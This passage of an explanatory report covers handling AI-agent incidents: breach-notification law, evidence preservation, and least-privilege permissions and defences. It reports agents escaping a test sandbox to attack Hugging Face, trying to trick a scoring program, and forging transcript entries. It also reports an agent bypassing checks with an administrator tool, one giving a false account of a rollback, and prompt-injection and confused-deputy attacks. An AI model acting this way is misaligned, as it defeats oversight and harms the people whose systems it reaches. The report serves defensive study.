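| Deadline | For the authority, 72 hours where feasible; for affected people, "without undue delay" | Up to 30 days for the assessment, then notification as soon as practicable |
| Who is told | The data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely; also the affected people, if the risk is high | The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner and the people at risk |
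| Main exemptions | Affected people need no notice if encryption protects the data or later steps have removed the high risk | Action that prevents the serious harm; most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less |

Under the GDPR, an organisation that misses the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach must explain why. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it need not report. If contacting each affected person would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. A company that processes data for another organisation must tell that organisation about a breach without undue delay.

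European regulators consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation first, but an organisation can't put off the deadline by choosing not to investigate.

If the shop falls under the GDPR or the UK's version of it, it has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to report it to the authority. If staff notice the trouble at 11:30 on a Tuesday and can already see that an e-mail contains the wrong person's details, the deadline is 11:30 on Friday. The 4,600 damaged rows count as a breach too, because the GDPR covers the alteration and loss of personal data. Restoring them reduces the risk to customers, but the breach still happened. In Australia, a deletion that exposes no data wouldn't normally have to be reported.

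The shop then has to judge the risk to the people whose details it sent out. Suppose 290 of the 300 e-mails reveal a name, an address and an ordinary purchase, while 10, including the one about Anna, suggest a health condition. The shop should report the whole incident to the authority. It would probably have to tell the 10 people directly, because disclosing health information can do serious harm. It is less clear whether it must tell the other 290. Revealing an address is much more dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner, and the shop doesn't know who is.

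A promise from Ben to delete the e-mail helps, but how much depends on who he is. European regulators give weight to such a promise when the organisation has good reason to trust the recipient, such as a regular supplier, but the shop knows almost nothing about Ben. In Australia, the duty to notify does not apply if prompt action prevents the serious harm, so a credible confirmation that he deleted the message unread might be enough.

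Neither law fits the Medicare case well. Both put the duties mainly on the organisation responsible for the data, which was Services Australia, and OpenAI found no evidence of access to personal information. So probably neither law gave OpenAI a deadline for reporting what its agent had done. Information Age reported that planned Australian standards for AI might require companies to report when their systems mistakenly hack others.

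A legal deadline also doesn't guarantee a quick answer. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* summarises a government audit, which found that the same agency missed the 30-day limit for assessing suspected breaches in both 2022–23 and 2023–24. From July 2019 to June 2025, the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time.

#### Proposed changes in the EU

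The 72-hour deadline for reporting to authorities may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that an organisation should have to tell the authority only if the risk was high enough that it also had to tell the affected people (Mondaq, *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*). The governments of the member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their position keeps the higher threshold and extends the deadline to 96 hours, according to a law firm's summary (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026).

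None of this was law by late November 2026. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament adopts its own position.

Under the proposal, the shop would still have to report because of the 10 e-mails about health, but it would have until Saturday. If all 300 had been like the other 290, it might not have to report. The proposal would spare authorities many minor reports, but they would have fewer chances to correct an organisation that had underestimated the risk.

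### Early notice or certainty

One argument for delaying disclosure is that early information is often wrong. In September, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agent's contact with the Institute of Health and Welfare as apparently "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent tried to obtain non-public data there. A company that tells 300 people about a breach and then withdraws the warning for 200 of them has frightened those 200 needlessly, and they may ignore the next warning. Publishing details of a vulnerability before anyone has repaired it can also help attackers.

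Most of these objections apply to public announcements and are much weaker against a private message to someone who can reduce the harm. OpenAI could have told Services Australia about the vulnerability in August without telling anyone else. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted this at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

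The GDPR lets an organisation send the authority what it knows within 72 hours and add the rest in stages, so it doesn't need a final count to make its first report. The shop could write on Tuesday afternoon that up to 300 people may be affected, and correct the number later.

The value of an early warning depends on what the recipient can do with it. A company whose token has leaked can revoke it within minutes, so even a false alarm does little harm. Anna can't make her health information secret again, but once she knows it was disclosed, she can be more careful with unexpected calls.

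The shop can write to the 300 recipients almost immediately, because their addresses are in its sending log. Asking them to delete the message may prompt some of them to read an e-mail they would otherwise have ignored, so the request should be short and shouldn't describe the contents. Contacting Anna and the others whose details went out takes longer, because somebody first has to open the e-mails and check whose details each one contains.

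## What evidence must be saved before anything is restored?

The shop's staff can tell from the sent e-mails whose details went out, but they also need to know which rows the agent changed, which token it used and why it acted as it did. That evidence is in the damaged database, the agent's history and several logs, and a hurried repair can destroy much of it.

### How recovery destroys evidence

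The shop should copy the damaged database first, then restore the older copy into a separate one. Restoring over the live database would erase the values that the agent wrote, which staff still need. They can make a conditional update only if they know that the agent changed an address to Hill Road, and knowing that the price was once £3 makes it easier to find the kettle sold for that amount. Wrong values can also point to the cause. If each altered order has the address from the row below it, for example, somebody probably matched two tables incorrectly.

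The agent's transcript is the saved sequence of its inputs, text and tool calls. Returning the agent to its 09:55 checkpoint can remove the part that covers the incident.

Switching off the agent's computer clears its working memory, including the list of running programs and open network connections. Many agents run in containers, which are isolated environments that a cloud service creates for one job. Deleting a container usually deletes any files the agent made inside it.

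Staff can revoke the agent's token or disconnect it from the network before they make copies. Either step stops most of the harm and leaves the data in place. They should record the token's permissions before changing them, because they will later need to know what the agent could have reached.

### What to collect first

RFC 3227, a guide to collecting evidence that Brezinski and Killalea wrote in 2002 for the internet's standards body, recommends starting with whatever will disappear soonest. It calls this the order of volatility and gives an example for a typical computer, which translates to the shop's agent roughly as follows:

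| Order in RFC 3227 | Equivalent for the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Processor registers and cache | The model's calculations in progress, which only the model provider could capture |
| 2. Network tables, running programs and memory | Open connections, and any part of the conversation that the agent program has not yet saved |
| 3. Temporary files | Query results and drafts in the agent's container |
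| 4. Disk | The damaged database, checkpoints and the agent's stored notes |
| 5. Remote logs and monitoring data | Logs from the tool server, and from the model, e-mail and payment providers |
| 6. Physical configuration and network layout | The agent's tools, permissions and connections |
| 7. Archived media | The 02:00 snapshot and the archived database log |

The order needs some adjusting for an agent. Network layout changed slowly in 2002, but today an administrator can correct an agent's permissions in seconds and leave no trace of the old ones. A provider may also delete its logs on a fixed schedule, so a remote log that expires tonight is more urgent to save than a disk that nobody is using.

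SP 800-86, a NIST guide by Kent and colleagues from 2006, divides the collection of data into three steps:

1. **Plan.** Staff rank the sources by likely value, volatility and the effort of collecting them.
2. **Acquire.** They copy the data, starting with the most urgent source.
3. **Verify.** They check that each copy matches the original.

For the shop, copying the agent's memory is urgent but may add little if the program saves its transcript after every step. The damaged database is more useful as evidence, and it changes every 11 seconds as new orders arrive. The payment provider's list of refunds is equally useful, but it will still exist next week. The shop might therefore pause the container and save its contents, copy the database, export the transcript, and then ask the providers to keep their records.

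### The records and what they answer

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has listed what an independent investigation of a misbehaving agent should find out. According to The Decoder, the list includes which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. An ordinary server log answers none of these questions, so the shop needs several kinds of record:

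| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Prompts, model version and settings | What did people ask the agent to do, and can staff repeat the run with the same model? |
| Tool calls with their arguments and replies | What did the agent request, and what had it read beforehand? |
| Token use | Which token authorised each request, and which machine presented it? |
| Database logs | Which rows changed, in which transaction and under which login? |
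| Outbound traffic | Which outside systems did the agent's machine contact, and how much data did it send? |
| Outside providers' request records | Which refunds, e-mails and model requests did other companies receive? |

The program that runs the agent usually also records its prompts and tool calls, so a fault in that program, or an agent that gains control of its machine, can affect both sets of records. The payment provider's records are a useful check because the agent normally can't alter them.

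Records of what the agent read are the most common gap, because many organisations log changes to data but not lookups. Without a log of reads, the shop can't determine which customers' details the agent saw.

### Tracing one deleted order

Suppose order 1907 appears in the restored copy but is missing from the damaged database. Staff can trace the deletion back to the agent if each log shares an identifier with the next:

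1. The database's recovery log shows that transaction 88213 deleted the order at 10:05:12. It doesn't contain the login or the text of the command.
2. The server's activity log links transaction 88213 to the support agent's login, a connection number and a command that deleted three orders. An administrator has to configure this log in advance.
3. The tool server's log links that connection to tool call 5531 and to a token with the identifier T-14.
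4. The agent's transcript contains call 5531 with the same command, the reply "3 rows deleted" and the support note that the agent had read just before.
5. The token service's log shows that it issued T-14 to the support agent at 09:30, with permission to change orders. It also shows that the request came from the agent's own server.

The logs should contain an identifier for the token and never the token itself, because anyone who read the log could then use it.

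A mismatch at any step is informative. If the request came from an unfamiliar address, somebody may have stolen the token. If the transcript has no call 5531, part of it may be missing, or another program may have used the token. Staff can also compare totals. If the agent's recorded calls account for only 588 of the 600 deleted orders, the other 12 need a different explanation.

The trace is much weaker when several programs share a credential. OpenAI reports in its *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 that many of its research programs shared one credential for an internal software store until early July. A record of that credential's use could not by itself identify the agent responsible.

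### Making the records trustworthy

#### Clocks

If the tool server's clock runs 40 seconds fast, it will record call 5531 at 10:05:52, after the deletion that the call caused. Customers placed three or four orders in those 40 seconds, so matching by time alone could link the call to the wrong change. If a clock has drifted, staff should note the difference before they correct it. They should also note the time zone, because 10:05 on a British summer morning is 09:05 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which many logs use.

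#### Hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Even a small change to the file produces a different hash, so staff can later show that a copy is the one they made on the day. A log can also chain its entries, by calculating each hash h<sub>i</sub> from the new record r<sub>i</sub> and the previous hash:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>)

Anyone who alters an old record has to recalculate every later hash to hide the change. An intruder who controls the log could do that, so the shop should regularly store the newest hash somewhere the agent can't reach. A matching hash shows only that a record hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, so a record that was false when the program wrote it will still match.

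#### Access and retention

The agent's login should be able to add log entries but not change or delete them. Investigators should work on copies, and the shop should record who opens them, since they contain customers' details.

Logs also have to last until somebody notices the incident. A log kept for 30 days could have expired before OpenAI found its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal. After an incident, staff should suspend automatic deletion of the relevant logs and ask outside providers to do the same.

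### The Hugging Face investigation

The most thoroughly documented agent incident so far shows how much depends on these records. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, some of the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. At first, each company had only part of the evidence.

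#### What the two companies had

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could reconstruct the intrusion but didn't know which model was behind it.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face rebuilt these actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base, and matched them to its own platform's logs. It retrieved the outside logs while stopping the intrusion. Those logs would probably have been lost if the machine's owner had simply deleted the machine.

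Hugging Face found from these records that the agents had reached the content of five customer datasets and, beyond that, only operational data about searches. But the agents had encrypted many of their commands, and the company could decipher most but not all of them.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face, in its own response, had already replaced two of those credentials and found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Until the companies compared these details, neither knew they were investigating the same incident.

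OpenAI had also saved evidence two weeks earlier. On 5 July it took its compromised software store offline and preserved the storage before bringing a rebuilt version into use. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the saved evidence did not prevent the intrusion because the people in charge of incident response had not yet recognised the significance of messages that agents had been leaving for one another in the store.

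#### What the independent investigation established

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes two main sources. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised, with over 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning about what to do.

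The records show that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face had inferred from the actions it reconstructed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The records led the investigators to conclude instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program. This conclusion is better supported because the agents discussed their aims in their messages and reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had mostly seen commands.

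To check how complete the transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. Part of the gap came from container resets, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent activity from the transcript, while the messages it had already posted stayed on the board. If the shop rewound its agent, the payment provider's records would likewise show refunds that the transcript no longer contained.

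The transcripts gave times only for the start and end of each run, so the investigators estimated the rest and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. OpenAI's table puts the first message-board entry at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put the first message at about 23:00. The earlier entry is probably a test, because Wijk and colleagues also found that the agent had learned how to create entries, and made some as tests, about seven hours before it wrote to anyone.

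#### What remained uncertain

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain false tool calls, in which the recorded command or reply doesn't match what happened. The agents made these entries to fool a scoring program that they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler false entries.

OpenAI's report, by contrast, states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may be referring to different logs, or may mean that nobody altered a log after the event, but neither report resolves this. Because the transcripts OpenAI supplied contained the false entries, an investigator can't treat a transcript as proof of what ran and should compare it with a record made outside the agent's machine.

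There is similar doubt about the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July and agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it by 19 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that any agent deleted or edited messages, but an earlier copy would have left less doubt. They also couldn't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July.

There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that a misleading description attached to malicious code was deceptive.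 This tendency weakens the conclusions about motive more than the basic counts.

Hugging Face used an AI model for its analysis too. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it ran an open model on its own machines. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. The shop should consider the risk of exposing credentials before it pastes its own logs into a chatbot.

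### Asking the agent what happened

Asking the agent why it deleted the orders can save time and give staff a useful lead, but they have to check the answer. Lemkin checked the Replit agent's statement about rollback and found that it was false.

A model that explains an action afterwards usually works from the transcript. It has no separate memory of why it chose that action, and may give a plausible reason instead of the real one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) gives a clear example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of it estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

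The reasoning that a model writes before it answers can also leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but staff cannot tell from a single explanation whether it is complete.

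Reasoning that an agent recorded at the time is better evidence than an explanation it gives later, because an upset customer's or manager's questions can't have influenced it. In the Hugging Face case, the agents often wrote openly about cheating, so investigators could learn a lot from their reasoning. But if the agents hadn't mentioned a motive, that would not have shown they didn't have it.

Suppose the shop's agent says it deleted cancelled orders because of an instruction in a support note. Staff can check whether the note exists and whether the agent read it before call 5531. They can then repeat the task on a test copy that isn't connected to real customers. If the agent deletes orders in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in none of 20 without it, the note very probably contributed.

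This test requires the same model version and settings, which may no longer be available. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack, so Wijk and colleagues could read its transcripts but couldn't run it.

### Keeping records and deleting personal data

The records that help an investigation contain a lot of personal data. Anna's address may be in the agent's prompt, a tool reply, the database's activity log and the copy of the damaged database. If she asks the shop to erase her data a week after the incident, the shop has to decide which of these records it may keep.

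Ding and colleagues list five rules for an agent's stored information, including that a deletion should reach everything derived from the deleted record and that the system should preserve provenance. An audit log that nobody can change makes it easy to preserve provenance but may break the deletion rule.

The GDPR allows exceptions to erasure, such as when an organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or handle legal claims. So the shop can probably keep the evidence about Anna while it investigates and while a claim is likely. It can't keep every customer's conversations for ever on the same grounds. France's data protection authority generally recommends keeping access logs for six months to a year.

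The shop can reduce the conflict by splitting each log entry in two. One part contains the time, the tool call, the token's identifier, the order number and the number of rows changed. The other contains names, addresses and messages, which the shop stores separately and deletes sooner. Order numbers count as personal data as long as the shop can link them to customers, so the first part needs a time limit too.

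Chained hashes make deletion harder, because removing Anna's address from an old entry changes the entry's hash. The shop can avoid this by encrypting each customer's details with a separate key and calculating the hashes from the encrypted text. To erase Anna's details, it must destroy every copy of her key, including those in backups. The log remains intact, but nobody can read that part of it.

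Replacing the address with a plain hash isn't enough, because the United Kingdom has roughly 30 million home addresses and an ordinary laptop could hash them all within minutes and find the match.

The shop can put a hold on records relevant to the incident, which suspends their normal deletion. It should limit the hold to the customers and hours involved, restrict who can read the records, and set a date for reviewing whether it still needs them.

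## How far do permissions set in advance limit the damage?

The token the shop's agent used that morning let it change and delete orders. An agent that answers questions about late parcels doesn't need to delete orders, so a token without delete permission would have prevented the 600 deletions whatever the model output.

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to check when somebody has misused a permission.

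### Measuring excess authority

A token's excess authority is the set of operations it permits but the task doesn't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) counts authority in pairs of an operation and a resource, such as "delete" and "production orders".

Suppose the shop has 3 environments (production, staging and development), each with 5 resources (orders, customers, support notes, payments and backups), and each resource allows 4 operations (read, add, change and delete). A token that allows everything grants 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 permissions. To find out why a parcel is late, the agent needs only the 3 permissions to read production orders, customers and support notes, so the other 57 are excess.

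| What the token allows | Permitted pairs | Excess pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, in all environments | 60 | 57 |
| Everything, in production only | 20 | 17 |
| Reading only, in production only | 5 | 2 |
| Reading the three resources the task needs | 3 | 0 |

The count can mislead because it gives every pair equal weight. Only two excess pairs remain in the third row, but one of them is read access to the backups, which contain a copy of everything else.

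Parkinson and colleagues also count whatever the agent can do with other credentials it can access. An agent that can read an administrator's password has an administrator's authority, even if its own login has few permissions.

GitHub, a service that stores program code in repositories, provides a real example. An older type of GitHub token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools. Someone has already exploited this unneeded access by placing an instruction in a public repository that led an agent to publish its user's private repositories. A token restricted to reading that one public repository would have prevented this, but it would have stopped the agent from doing the user's next task, fixing a program.

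#### Railway's four scopes

A token's scope is the range of things it gives access to. Abdelwahab lists four kinds at Railway, from broadest to narrowest:

| Scope | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account | Everything in the user's account, across all workspaces |
| Workspace | One team's workspace |
| Project | One project, or one environment within it |
| OAuth | What the user has explicitly granted to an outside application |

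The token in the PocketOS case had account scope, although its owner had created it only to manage web domains. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

A project token limited to the staging environment would have kept the agent away from the production volume. But as Abdelwahab describes them, the account, workspace and project scopes differ only in where a token works, so a project token for production could presumably still have deleted the volume. To offer a token that can only change domains, Railway would have to let users choose which operations a token allows as well as where it works.

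### Where to cut an agent's rights

The shop can restrict its agent at several levels:

| Level | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Every tool the server offers | Order lookup and e-mail |
| Single calls | Any call with a valid token | Only calls that fit the current task |
| Arguments | A refund of any amount to any card | At most the order's total, to the card that paid |
| Returned data | The whole order | The delivery status |
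| Duration | Until someone revokes the token | Until the conversation ends |
| Delegation | A helper agent gets the same token | A helper agent can read one order |

Removing a tool from the model's tool list is easy and prevents some accidents, but it doesn't change what the token permits. The PocketOS agent didn't need a deletion tool, because it could run commands on the computer and send a request to Railway's API directly.

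*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that a program should check permission at every tool call, not just when the agent starts. The reason given is that a valid token doesn't show that the user authorised the particular action.

Permissions also need to check the values an agent passes to a tool, not just the tool's name. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text. In the test, a homeowner asked an agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID to the message. The agent called exactly the tools it had planned, but gave the attacker access. The shop's refund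 tool should therefore accept only an order number, and look up the card and the maximum amount itself.

Limiting the data a tool returns reduces what the agent can later disclose by mistake. If the tool had returned only the delivery status of Anna's order, the agent couldn't have told Ben that she had bought a blood glucose meter.

Giving tokens a short lifetime helps mainly when they are stolen or forgotten. The shop's agent received its token at 09:30. A one-hour lifetime would have ended the damage at 10:30 instead of 11:30 only if the agent had not renewed the token, and most agent programs renew their tokens automatically. To limit a running agent, the token service has to refuse renewal when no task is open.

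#### Agents that act through other agents

An agent can also get another agent to do what it has no right to do itself. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this by installing a search agent from an outside supplier in a system where another agent controlled the door lock. The search agent couldn't open the door, but its hidden instructions made it ask the other agents to unlock it, and the lock agent complied. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them.

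Surapani and colleagues recommend that authority shrink each time one agent passes a task to another. This only helps if the lock agent checks whose authority is behind the request, not just its own authority.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses what agents can do in combination. For example, an agent that cannot read the payments table may still be able to approve another agent's request to read it. He proposes drawing a graph of which agents can influence one another, through messages or through data that one writes and another reads, and examining what they could do together. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but a shop with three agents could draw this graph on paper.

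### Database roles, row limits and backups

A role in PostgreSQL is a database account, or a group of accounts, with its own permissions. These two commands let the agent's role read orders and support notes and edit one column:

`GRANT SELECT ON orders, support_notes TO support_agent;`

`GRANT UPDATE (delivery_note) ON orders TO support_agent;`

The database will refuse if the role tries to delete an order or change a price, unless someone has given the role further rights elsewhere. But if the role can delete customers, and the database automatically deletes a customer's orders along with the customer, the role can still delete orders by deleting the customer. A query that seems only to read can also call a function that changes data with the rights of the function's owner.

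An administrator can restrict a role to certain rows as well. With row security switched on for the orders table, this policy shows the agent only one customer's orders:

`CREATE POLICY one_customer ON orders TO support_agent USING (customer_id = current_setting('shop.customer')::int);`

The program around the model sets the customer's number at the start of each conversation. The policy is safe only if the agent has to use prepared queries, because an agent that can write its own SQL can also change the number. The support notes need a similar policy.

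The shop can also limit how many rows the agent changes. PostgreSQL has no built-in setting for this, so the tool has to count the changed rows inside the transaction and cancel the transaction if there are too many. A limit on each call isn't enough, because the agent can make many calls. A limit of 50 rows a day would have reduced the number of damaged rows from 4,600 to 50, and a limit of £300 a day on refunds would have reduced the number of wrong refunds from 40 to 10.

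The agent needs no access to the backups, so a different account should control them. The program that makes backups needs permission to add new copies, but not to delete old ones. Some storage services can also lock a copy for a set period, during which even its owner can't delete it.

These permissions don't ensure that the agent writes correct values. If its job includes editing delivery notes, it canenter an incorrect note even when it has the correct customer, and the database will accept it.

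### Reading private data and sending it out

A read-only login would have prevented the damage to all 4,600 rows but not the 300 e-mails, which required only read access to other customers' details and the agent's separate permission to send mail.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, fetch something private and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack. Each permission may look harmless on its own in a review, so the shop has to restrict the combination.

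The restriction must also cover what the agent has already read. If the agent loses access to the orders table at 10:00, the orders it read at 09:55 are still in its conversation. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that a session keep its "private data" label until the system discards the whole conversation.

The ways an agent can send data out are easy to overlook. A tool for reading the web, for example, can also send short messages. To open a page, the agent sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and the address can contain private data.

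The shop's agent needs all three parts of the combination for its ordinary work, because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and writes back. The shop can make each part narrower:

- The agent sees the data of one customer at a time.
- It starts a new conversation for each customer, so that it carries nothing over.
- The e-mail tool takes a customer number and looks up the address itself.
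- The agent has no right to change the stored e-mail addresses.

With these limits in place, an e-mail to Ben could contain only Ben's own data. The agent could still send him a wrong or confusing message, but it couldn't disclose Anna's order.

### Agents that use more power than they need

Telling an agent to use the least powerful tool that works may not be enough. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents choose such a tool when there is no attacker. They wrote 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and computer infrastructure. Each scenario gave the agent three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any one of which could complete the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient.

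The first call to each lower-privilege tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeded. The higher-privilege tools worked at once. The agent had up to five turns, and the researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool when it had not yet tried a lower-privilege one that could do the task.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small open models, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

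Most of GPT-5.2's lapses followed an error. It chose a higher-privilege tool from the start in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. In one example, a user asked an agent running a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal tool returned an error message that the service was briefly unreachable, with an instruction to try again. The agent instead used an administrator's tool that forced the entry and bypassed all the checks.

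These rates come from a simulation in which ordinary tools always failed at first, so they don't show how often an agent in real use oversteps. The best models tested also did far better than the small ones, and newer models may do better still. But temporary errors are common in real systems, and the shop can't control when the model will overstep.

#### The effect of instructions and training

Yang and colleagues then found that training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. With a method called AgentAlign, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense, because a request to enrol a student isn't harmful, so there is nothing to refuse.

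Instructions to prefer lower privileges, and to retry before using higher ones, reduced the rate, but they worked less well once tools began to fail. Training the models specifically on the choice between tools worked better:

| Model | Rate after training |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 39.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.02% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 18.93% |

For Qwen3-8B, this is less than half the original rate, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. The researchers built the training and test scenarios in the same way, though with no overlap, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Even after training, Qwen3-8B used too powerful a tool in more than a quarter of the scenarios. If the shop doesn't want its agent to use an administrator's tool, it should make sure that the agent's token doesn't give access to it.

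### Programs that check every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes an agent's permissions as the task proceeds. A language model writes rules listing the permitted tools and arguments, and an ordinary program blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to do what an e-mail from Alice says:

1. At first, the agent can only search for that e-mail.
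2. Alice's e-mail asks for a summary of recent messages, posted in the chat service Slack. The language model proposes adding the tools for this, and somebody has to approve.
3. The agent looks up the Slack account that should receive the summary. The model narrows the rule to that account, and the change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing the e-mail tool, the system again asks for approval, and the approver can refuse.

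The system checks whether a rule change expands or narrows the agent's permissions with a solver, a program that can prove whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones didn't. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another set, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as good at their tasks. On AgentDojo, only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

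SEAGENT, a system from Ji and colleagues, tracks how information moves between agents, tools and databases. Staff label each tool by whether it handles personal data, whether its content is trustworthy and how much harm it could do. The system then graphs the information flow and checks it against a list of forbidden patterns. One rule forbids the agent from sending e-mail after it has used a highly sensitive tool that returns personal data.

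No attack succeeded against SEAGENT in the researchers' tests, and it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. An earlier system, IsolateGPT, completed up to 34% fewer tasks and raised false alarms in up to 20% of tasks that needed several tools.

These are strong results, but both teams tested their own systems on known types of attack. Ji and colleagues also assume that an agent exceeds its rights only when an attacker prompts it to, which Yang and colleagues' results contradict. SEAGENT allows any call that doesn't match a forbidden pattern, so it could let through a mistake nobody foresaw, such as the shop's wrong join. Progent blocks unlisted calls, so it fails more safely but interrupts more unfamiliar work.

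*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent doesn't check the text an agent writes to its user, which can also disclose data. It adds that a planted instruction may cause the system to loosen its own rules. The approval step can prevent this unless the shop sets it to approve everything automatically.

### Asking for approval when an action is hard to undo

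A shop could instead let its agent work freely on anything it can reverse, and ask a person about the rest. Waghmare and Sufi, whose experiments tested how well files and databases recover, propose five classes for this purpose. The examples here come from the shop:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act | Look up an order |
| R1 | Fully restorable | Act, then report | Edit a private note after saving the old text |
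| R2 | Another action can make up for it at a known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Book a courier who charges for cancellation |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person or an outside process | Ask each time | Remove a colleague's access |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act alone | Send an e-mail to a customer |

An action counts as R1 only if someone has saved the old state, the agent already has the right to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. If the save fails, the action returns to its higher class.

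Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. In their draft registry, 333 tools are in R0, 115 are in R4, and 88 are in between. According to this draft, more than half of the tools that change something can do something irreversible.

The draft needs more checking. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of those 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The mismatches show that the definitions leave a lot of room for judgement, for example about whether to count people who might notice a change before anyone reverses it. They don't show that half the registry is wrong, because Sufi was a co-author and some of the AI system's suggestions contained errors.

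#### Replaying recorded attacks

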